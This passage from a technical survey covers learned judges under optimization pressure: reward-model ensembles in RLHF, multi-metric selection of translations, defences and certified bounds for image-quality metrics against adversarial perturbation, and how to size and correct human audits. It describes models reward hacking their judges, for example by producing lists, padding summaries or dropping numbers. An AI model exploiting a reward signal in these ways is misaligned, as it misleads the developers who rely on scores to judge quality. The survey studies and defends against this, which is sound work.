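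On ordinary answers, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run overrated each other's choices more, as the two-judge model predicts for a higher $r$. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones:

| Summaries chosen by | Win rate |
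|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs, averaged | 90.0% |

Here, taking the mean usually did as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarization task. Together with the results from Coste and colleagues, this suggests that cautious rules help when the individual judges are unreliable.

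Even the more diverse ensembles failed in ways that looked like output C:

- Assistants trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this form.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

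In each case, the ensemble's members rewarded the same habit. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. A penalty for disagreement steers training away from answers the judges score differently, but it can't prevent training from exploiting the errors they share.

The researchers had no human ratings of the final answers. Their larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, and it detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a separate language model.

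### Why more judges may not be enough

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for optimization with a KL penalty. The ensemble is $n$ reward models drawn at random from all those that a training procedure could produce. As $n$ grows, the quality reached by optimizing the ensemble's average approaches the quality reached by optimizing the average of all the models the procedure could produce, and the expected difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If the procedure is unbiased, that limit is the result of optimizing true quality. If every run tends to learn that longer answers are better, the error remains in the limit.

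The proof also shows how strong optimization weakens the guarantee. Its bound on the difference contains a constant that, for scores between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, can be as large as

$$\frac{e^{2/\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is about 7, but with $\lambda=0.1$ it is almost 5 billion, so the bound becomes useless for any realistic number of judges. The bound describes a worst case, and real ensembles, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test, may do much better.

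Running several large judges takes a lot of compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less. Some share one network and give each member its own final layer or its own LoRA matrices. Others average the weights of several reward models into one. According to *UMM-RM*, one comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles with separate final layers. Sharing more of the network saves compute but probably also raises $r$.

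Ensemble members that measure different things should share fewer errors, as in the Fréchet losses built on several networks and the combined rewards for image generators.

### Choosing translations with several metrics

Machine translation offers evidence from human raters. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 candidate translations of each passage, then chose one with either a single metric or an ensemble. The best ensemble ranked the candidates under each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Ranking puts all metrics on the same scale and limits the effect of a highly inflated score, which can't count for more than first place.

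The study covered six language pairs with 400 passages each. Professional-style error annotation gave each translation a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than the model's default output. In four cases they were significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other neural metrics. The ensemble, which combined neural metrics with formulas that count matching words or characters, beat the default output overall ($p<0.001$).

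Kovacs and colleagues also published average error scores by type of text for two language pairs:

| Text | Default output | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English to German, reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
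| Chinese to English, reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

The ensemble improved on the default output for five of the seven types, and MetricX did so for three. Most of these differences are too small to be statistically clear. Only one person rated each passage, though the same person rated all of its translations.

An ensemble can catch errors that individual metrics miss. In one Chinese sentence, a seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or xCOMET gave a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, so checking the MetricX selection with xCOMET would have missed the mistake. CometKiwi and COMET gave that translation low scores, and selecting with the ensemble gave one without the mistake.

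Using an ensemble of many metrics to choose translations leaves few or no metrics held out for evaluation. As the ensemble covers more of the available metrics, its developers depend more on human ratings to find out whether it worked.

### Several metrics as an evaluation

An ensemble can also evaluate a system that was tuned to one of its members or to a related metric. WMT's organisers did this in 2024 with AutoRank. For each language pair, AutoRank rescales each metric's average system scores to run from 1 to the number of systems, then averages them across metrics. This gives each metric equal weight but doesn't correct errors that the metrics share.

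Pombal and colleagues designed MintAdjust to correct a metric that has influenced a system. They tested it on Tower-v2, which had used COMET to choose its translations:

1. Take translations from a system that no metric tuned. Score each one with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict COMET's score from the other four.
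3. Score the tuned system's translations with the four other metrics, and have the forest predict COMET's score from them.
4. Average the predictions and use them in place of COMET's own scores. Do the same for the rival systems.

In the main test, the untuned system was Tower-v2 without the selection step. If COMET gives a chosen translation an unusually high score that the other metrics don't support, the prediction will be lower.

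To measure the benefit, Pombal and colleagues compared each metric's preferences with human ratings on pairs of systems that included Tower-v2. For each pair, a statistical test gives one $p$-value for the human preference, $p_h$, and one for the metric's preference, $p_m$. The metric's score is $1-|p_h-p_m|$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when the difference between the systems is as clear in the metric's results as in the human ratings. If $p_h$ is 0.02 and $p_m$ is 0.40, the score is 0.62. The table shows the average scores, with "strong rivals" referring to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

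| Method | All rivals | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank, rescaling each translation's score | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all rivals, MintAdjust is practically tied with plain COMET, the metric it is meant to correct. Against strong rivals, it improves on COMET by 0.0071, but that figure comes from at most 32 pairs of systems, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

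The gain is so small partly because the forest learns to predict COMET scores, not human ratings, so it gives weight to any metric that shares COMET's errors. Those metrics also overrate translations chosen by COMET, so the prediction is still partly inflated. With only one other metric, the method would do little more than convert that metric's scores to COMET's scale, and the ranking would stay almost the same.

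The choice of metrics mattered more. With only metrics that use a reference translation, MintAdjust's accuracy across all rivals rose to 0.8512, and to 0.8656 when the forest was trained on all the other systems. The version of AutoRank that rescales each translation's score reached 0.8457 with the same metrics. But 0.8656 is the highest accuracy among 18 versions of MintAdjust that the researchers tried on the same test data, so it probably overstates that version's accuracy on new systems.

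### Cleaning the image first

Hardening aims to make a single judge less sensitive to adversarial perturbations. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) presented the first benchmark of such defences for image-quality metrics, covering 25 defences and 14 attacks. The simplest defences alter the image before scoring it and leave the metric unchanged. The researchers tested these against attackers who didn't know about the defence and attackers who knew about it and could compute gradients through it. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings.

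| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 | |
| Mirroring the image | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Resizing | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Adding random noise | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| JPEG compression (differentiable version) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model (DiffPure) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Mirroring probably works because a perturbation matches the metric's gradient pixel by pixel, and a flip destroys that match. An attacker who knows about the flip can compute the perturbation for the mirrored image, and the defence then does worse than no defence. JPEG compression held up best in this comparison and reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary images.

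The results behind these averages vary widely across metrics and attacks. Gushchin and colleagues also chose each defence's settings based on its results against unaware attackers, so the middle column somewhat overstates how well the defences work.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the judge's weights. At each step, an attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the judge's error as large as possible, and training then reduces that error:

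$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(J_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the judge's weights, $y$ is the human rating of the image $x$, and $L$ is the loss. A perturbation can also lower an image's real quality, so the old rating $y$ may no longer be quite right. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that an earlier attempt made three metrics more robust but lowered their correlation with human ratings.

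To fix this, Gushchin and colleagues lower the rating in proportion to the visible damage. If the similarity formula SSIM gives 0.95 for the two images, where 1 means identical, a rating of 4.0 becomes 3.8. In tests on two metrics, they got their best results with this correction and the weakest of three training attacks, which changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Stronger training attacks made the metrics less robust overall but improved their agreement with people on ordinary images.

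*BiRQA*, a full-reference metric, avoids having to invent new ratings. Its training leaves some images in each batch unattacked as anchors. It then penalizes the metric if an attacked image scores above the nearest anchor with a higher human rating or below the nearest one with a lower rating. If the anchors' scores are accurate to within $a$, each attacked image has anchors within $b$ of its rating on both sides, and no score passes its anchor by more than $c$, then every error in the batch is at most

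$$a+b+c$$

On a ten-point scale with $a=0.1$, $b=0.25$ and $c=0.1$, no score is off by more than 0.45. This bound applies only to batches that meet these conditions, so it may not hold for a new image or a stronger attack.

*BiRQA* tests its hardened metric against four attacks that were not used in training, giving the attackers full access to the metric. Hardening raised the metric's rank correlation with human ratings under these attacks from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. The metric also matched or beat earlier ones on ordinary images. These results qualify the claim in *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) that adversarial training protects only against the attacks used in it, though four attacks are a small sample.

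Penalizing the judge's gradient during training takes less compute. The one-step attack raises the score by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, so adding a multiple of $\sum_i|g_i|$ to the training loss reduces that increase. The penalty can't be too large, because a judge with no gradient would give every image the same score. The penalty also controls the gradient only at the training images, while an attack with many steps can move to images where the gradient is larger.

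### Certified bounds

Certification aims to limit how far any attack of a given size can move a score, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing does this by scoring many copies of an image with random noise added. One version, median smoothing, reports the median of those scores. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has length $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes), the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

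$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The two percentiles are the 31st and 69th for a perturbation half as long as $\sigma$, and the 16th and 84th for one as long as $\sigma$. More noise therefore protects against larger perturbations, but it also hides the fine defects that the metric is supposed to detect.

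In the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, plain smoothing had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings on ordinary images and 0.59 under attack. Removing the noise with a diffusion model before scoring raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.76. Each attack involved only ten images, too few for a precise comparison. The results also aren't split by whether the attacker knew about the defence, although the guarantee applies either way.

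The guarantees covered only very small changes. For the four methods that sort images into quality classes, the class could not change under perturbations of length up to about 0.2. The benchmark's images have 512 by 384 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 589,824 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every value by one level out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 3.0, about 15 times the guaranteed limit. Typical attacks change values by several levels, and ordinary sharpening or a few training steps can change an image far more. The certificate also limits only how much the score can change, so a judge that overrates oversharpened pictures can still be certified.

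*FS-IQA* reduces the loss of accuracy by adding noise to the network's features instead of the image. The image passes through the main network once, and a small network then scores 2,000 noisy copies of the features. Correlation with human ratings was up to 30.9% higher than with earlier certified methods, and certification took 20.6% less time.

To translate feature noise of size $\sigma_f$ into a limit on changes to the image, *FS-IQA* divides it by the largest factor $s$ by which the network stretches a small change:

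$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma_f}{s}$$

With $\sigma_f=0.1$ and $s=2$, the limit is 0.05. But $s$ describes the network only very close to the original image and can grow before the change reaches that limit, so the limit is an estimate, not a strict guarantee. *FS-IQA* does not certify images for which $s$ is close to zero, because the formula would then give an enormous limit.

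## What can human audits recover, and how large must they be?

Held-out judges, ensembles and hardened judges can all miss errors that people would notice. A human audit, which is a planned sample of human judgements, can measure a system's average quality even when the judge is badly wrong, as long as people rate the right outputs. The judge's scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed, but they help least when optimization has made them less reliable, which is when developers most need an audit.

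### Which outputs to rate

The audit has to sample outputs of the optimized system itself, because older ratings cover different flaws. FSIM, for example, tracked human ratings closely on the LIVE database but not on outputs of the networks that Ding and colleagues trained. They also warn that researchers have reused the traditional rating databases so heavily that newer metrics may be overfitted to them.

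The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs users will receive. If a system shows the best of 100 candidates, people should rate the candidates it selects. The results apply only to the kind of output that people rated. For example, the ratings Tan and colleagues collected for Japanese translations couldn't reveal the failures in Icelandic.

### The size of a plain preference test

The simplest audit asks people to choose between an output of the new system and one of the old. If people really prefer the new system with probability $p$, the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish this from an even split is about

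$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when choices split evenly.

| True preference for the new system | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 49 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

If a system's win rate is half as far above 50%, an audit needs four times as many human comparisons to detect the lead. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so small audits can confirm large improvements but can't rank close competitors. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) collected several dozen human comparisons for each of twelve text generators and used them only to sort the generators into broad tiers.

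The comparisons also have to be independent, and votes by the same person usually aren't. If each rater casts $m$ votes and any two of those votes have correlation $c$, the variance of the result grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)c$. If 12 people cast 65 votes each, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the factor 4.2, so the 780 votes carry about as much information as 186 independent ones. Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people for more votes.

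### Correcting many scores with a few ratings

A judge can score every output cheaply, while people can rate only some. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Let $J$ be the judge's score and $H$ the human rating. With $N$ unaudited outputs and $n$ audited ones, the estimate of average quality is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-J_j)$$

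The first part of the estimate is the judge's average score on the unaudited outputs. The second is the average human score minus the average judge score on the audited outputs, which corrects the judge's bias. Suppose the judge's average is 4.1 on 10,000 unaudited outputs. On 200 audited outputs, people average 3.4 and the judge averages 4.0, so the correction is −0.6 and the estimate is 3.5.

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the judge's mean score is added once and subtracted once. This requires the audited and unaudited outputs to come from the same distribution, so human ratings of last year's system can't correct the judge's scores for this year's.

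The two parts use different outputs, so they are independent and their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{var}(J)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{var}(H-J)}{n}$$

With many judge scores, the first term almost disappears. Using the human ratings alone would give a variance of $\mathrm{var}(H)/n$, so the corrected audit is worth about

$$n\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(H)}{\mathrm{var}(H-J)}$$

ordinary ratings. The table shows this for 200 ratings with a human variance of 1.

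| Variance of human minus judge | Equivalent number of ratings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 800 | ±0.07 |
| 0.9 | 222 | ±0.13 |
| 1.0 | 200 | ±0.14 |
| 1.5 | 133 | ±0.17 |

From the audit, developers learn how far the judge overstates quality (the average of $H-J$) and how much its scores improve the corrected estimate (the variance ratio). A judge that overrates everything by exactly one point has a large bias, but $H-J$ does not vary, so its scores are as useful after correction as they would be without the bias.

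To learn whether the judge is informative about two particular systems, developers can run both on the same inputs, then replace $H$ with the difference between the systems' ratings on each input and $J$ with the difference between their scores. If the ratio is close to 1 or below it, the judge's scores don't improve this plain correction, though they may still improve a weighted version.

Noisy human ratings can make a good judge look poor. When two rating runs on the same clips have a correlation of 0.5, as with DNSMOS, half the variance in the ratings is noise. Even a perfect judge can't predict that half, so it could at most double the audit's effective sample size.

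### How much a judge can save

The plain correction can be worse than ignoring the judge, as in the last row of the table. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that avoids this by averaging the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate, with a weight of $\lambda$ on the first. The best weight is

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(H,J)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{var}(J)}$$

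At this weight, the variance is never higher than with human ratings alone. If the judge scores many outputs, the audit is as precise as about $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between $H$ and $J$. The weight also corrects for a judge whose scores are too spread out. Suppose the human variance is 1, the judge's variance is 4 and their correlation is 0.9. The differences then have a variance of 1.4, so the plain correction is less precise than human ratings alone. With the best weight, the same audit is as precise as 5.3 times as many human ratings.

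In the best-of-100 example, selection lowers this correlation from 0.71 in the full pool to 0.30 among the top 1%. With noise-free raters, the judge would double the value of an audit of ordinary outputs but increase the value of an audit of the selected ones by only about 10%.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that if a judge giving pass-or-fail verdicts is no more accurate at the task than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks, and a judge is right 90% of the time about both successes and failures. Its verdicts would make 200 human labels as informative as about 328 without the judge. In their experiments with language models, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The theorem doesn't apply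 directly to ratings of sound or images, where a judge needn't be able to do the task, but the formula with $\rho$ does.

High agreement with human raters isn't enough either. If a judge and human raters agree on a share $r$ of pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge's estimate of a system's success rate can still be off by $1-r$ in either direction. Two systems could then appear in the wrong order unless their real success rates differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement.

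*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If each side won about half the comparisons and the judge erred equally often in both directions, $\rho^2$ would be about 0.13, so a preference test that needs 784 human comparisons without the judge would still need at least 679 with it. The paper proposes using the judge only on comparisons where a second model predicts that the judge will agree with people.

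Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned the variance formula into a planning rule. Let $n^*$ be the number of ratings an audit would need without a judge, and let $N$ now be the total number of outputs, including the audited ones. Solving Kim's formula for the required human ratings gives

$$n=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1/n^*-\rho^2/N}$$

If $n^*$ is 200, $\rho^2$ is 0.70 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. More judge scores can't reduce the required number of human ratings below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here.

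The rule needs an estimate of $\rho^2$ in advance, and a pilot on ordinary outputs will tend to overestimate it for an optimized system. If the real value in this example is 0.40, the 65 ratings give only as much precision as 106 human ratings alone would. A safer plan is to run the pilot on the optimized system and calculate the final margin of error from the audit itself.

### Sampling by score

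Developers can also use the judge to decide which outputs people should rate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They hid the human labels and revealed only those each method selected, usually a quarter of the total.

The simplest method sorts outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, samples the same share of each bin at random, and averages the human ratings, weighting each bin by its size. The bins prevent the sample from having too many high or low scores by chance, and the scores themselves are not included in the average. On the preference collections, ignoring the scores produced 1.07 to 1.62 times as much squared error as this method. Adding the best possible linear correction to the binned method would have reduced its error by only another 1.00%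 to 5.27%.

Giving more ratings to some bins than to others is riskier. When Liu and colleagues favoured bins where the judge's scores implied uncertain outcomes, the effect on squared error for the question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge's scores implied that nearly all the answers in the top bin were correct, so the method cut that bin's ratings from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. An audit of an optimized system could easily repeat this mistake, because optimization pushes outputs toward undeserved high scores.

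Another option is to collect some ratings first and use them to decide where to collect the rest. One such method lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems compared with relying on scores alone. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for a related case, in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next. Most existing methods assume that earlier votes have no such influence.

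### Audits aimed at disagreement

Two judges agree on most outputs, so a random sample spends few ratings on the cases that distinguish them. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) construct images on which two judges disagree as much as possible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a version of the search that uses gradients. For judges A and B, it works roughly like this:

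1. Add noise to a reference image and make two copies of the result.
2. Calculate the gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ of the two judges' scores for each copy.
3. Remove the part of B's gradient that would change A's score:

$$g=g_B-\frac{g_B\cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\,g_A$$

4. Move one copy a small step along $g$ and the other a small step against its own $g$, then repeat from step 2.
5. Do the whole search again with the judges' roles reversed.

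The first search produces two images that A scores about equally and B scores very differently. If people easily see a difference between them, A misses something that B detects. If they hardly see one, B's score depends on something that doesn't matter to people. Wang and Simoncelli therefore prefer the judge whose extreme pairs people can more easily tell apart.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) applies similar reasoning to networks that recognise objects. When two networks give incompatible answers, any human answer counts against at least one of them, so every rating is informative. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, by Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, extends the approach to larger groups of judges when people can rate only a few samples.

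Constructed images may not resemble anything a real system produces. To audit a particular system, developers can instead search its finished outputs for cases where the target judge and a held-out judge disagree. This is a quick way to find what the target judge overrates, but developers can't use the raw results to estimate average quality or an overall win rate.

Suppose two judges disagree on 500 of 10,000 comparisons between a new and an old system. People rate 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,500. They prefer the new system in 20 of the first group and 62 of the second, which is 41% of all ratings. But each rating in the first group represents 5 comparisons and each rating in the second represents 95, so the correct estimate is

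$$\frac{500\times0.20+9{,}500\times0.62}{10{,}000}=59.9\%$$

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for 200 ratings chosen at random, but this sample provides more information about the disagreements. If people had rated only the disagreements, no weighting could have recovered the overall figure.

An audit of disagreements also can't find errors that both judges share. If both overrate oversharpened pictures, their scores agree, and the search never selects those pictures for people to rate. Random sampling remains the only protection against such errors.

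### An audit that found a judge out of date

GenEval, a 2023 test, uses 553 prompts to measure whether image generators follow simple instructions, such as to show a certain number of objects or a certain colour. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and CLIP identifies their colours. When GenEval was new, its verdicts matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous.

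*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) audited the old test with eight generators released over about three years. Three people checked every image, including extra sets made from more detailed versions of the prompts, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table shows the results with the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
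| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

Here the judge scored the better generators too low, the opposite of what overoptimization would produce. Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to generators now making different kinds of images, which the older detector and CLIP no longer handle reliably. So a judge can need an audit even if nobody has trained on it.

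The rank correlation between GenEval scores and human ratings is still 0.90, but Gemini ranks third on GenEval and first in the human ratings. With the more detailed prompts, the last four generators in the table all scored between 94.8 and 96.7 in the human ratings, so they had little room to improve. Their GenEval scores ranged from 79.6 to 87.2, which made it look as though they had more.

The published averages also limit how much GenEval's verdicts on Gemini could help a corrected audit. In the best case, GenEval's only errors were failing correct images. The human variance is then 0.064 and the variance of the differences is 0.146, so 200 human ratings with the plain correction would be only as precise as 88 human ratings alone. With the best weight, they would be as precise as 259. At the 83% agreement measured when GenEval was new, the figures would have been about 294 and 354, assuming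 equal numbers of correct and incorrect images and balanced errors.

*EPIC* (2026) checked a newer generator less thoroughly. GenEval failed 227 of the generator's images, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct. This is consistent with the human audit, but GPT-5.5 is also a learned judge. Rechecking only the failures also can't lower the score, because it misses any images that GenEval wrongly passed.

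The replacement test, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts, and the best generator satisfied only 35.8% of the prompts that people checked. Its judge, Soft-TIFA, has a vision-language model answer a separate question about each object, attribute and relation, then combines the probabilities of the right answers. It scores a correct image higher than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt.

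Kamath and colleagues also ran VQAScore and Soft-TIFA on three generations of the same vision-language model. VQAScore agreed well with people on image generators older than the model it used, and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less, though they warn that a larger change in the images could affect it too. Soft-TIFA's scores already need correcting if readers take them as success rates, since it gives Gemini 44.6 for whole prompts, while people gave 31.0.

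### What raters can't settle

Raters disagree, but asking several people about each output is usually a poor use of a fixed budget. If $n$ outputs each get $k$ ratings, with a quality variance of $\mathrm{var}(Q)$ and independent rater noise of $\mathrm{var}(N)$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(N)}{nk}$$

For a fixed total $nk$, this is smallest when $k=1$. If both variances are equal, 600 ratings spread over 600 outputs give half the variance of three ratings for each of 200 outputs. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues used one rater per image in the main study because three people had agreed unanimously on 91% of 200 cases in a pilot. A few repeated ratings are still useful for estimating the noise.

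Specialised work needs expert raters, who are harder to replace. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to evaluate language models on business decisions. It acknowledges that another group would have produced different numbers, and that adding later models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. Human scores from different years may therefore not be comparable. Having raters rescore some old outputs in each new audit would show how much their standards have changed.

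More ratings also don't remove a bias that raters share. If people tend to choose the louder recording or the more colourful picture, a larger audit only measures that tendency more precisely. Correcting a judge with such ratings builds the same bias into the corrected score. Judges trained on ratings from similar people may reward the same surface features, and the audit will then count their mistakes as correct.

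A better procedure can remove some of this bias. For example, the PESQ listening test played all recordings at the same loudness. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether an image matched its prompt and whether it was well made, so that raters wouldn't credit an attractive image for objects it left out. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, point out that nobody had systematically measured how the choice of prompts, the human annotations and the evaluation task affect such results. An audit should report all three along with its score.

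Human ratings can also become an optimization target. Suppose a team audits 20 equally good checkpoints with 200 comparisons each and keeps the one with the highest preference rate. Chance alone will give that checkpoint an apparent preference rate of about 57%. The team needs a new audit of the chosen checkpoint, just as it would after choosing with a held-out judge.

Retraining the judge on the audit's ratings also violates an assumption of prediction-powered inference, that the judge had no access to the ratings used to correct it. A judge that has memorised those 200 ratings will match them almost exactly, so the correction will be close to zero and the margin of error far too small, even though its scores for all other outputs may be as wrong as before. A team that trains on its audits therefore has to keep some ratings out of training, and needs ratings of new outputs after it optimizes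 the system against the retrained judge.
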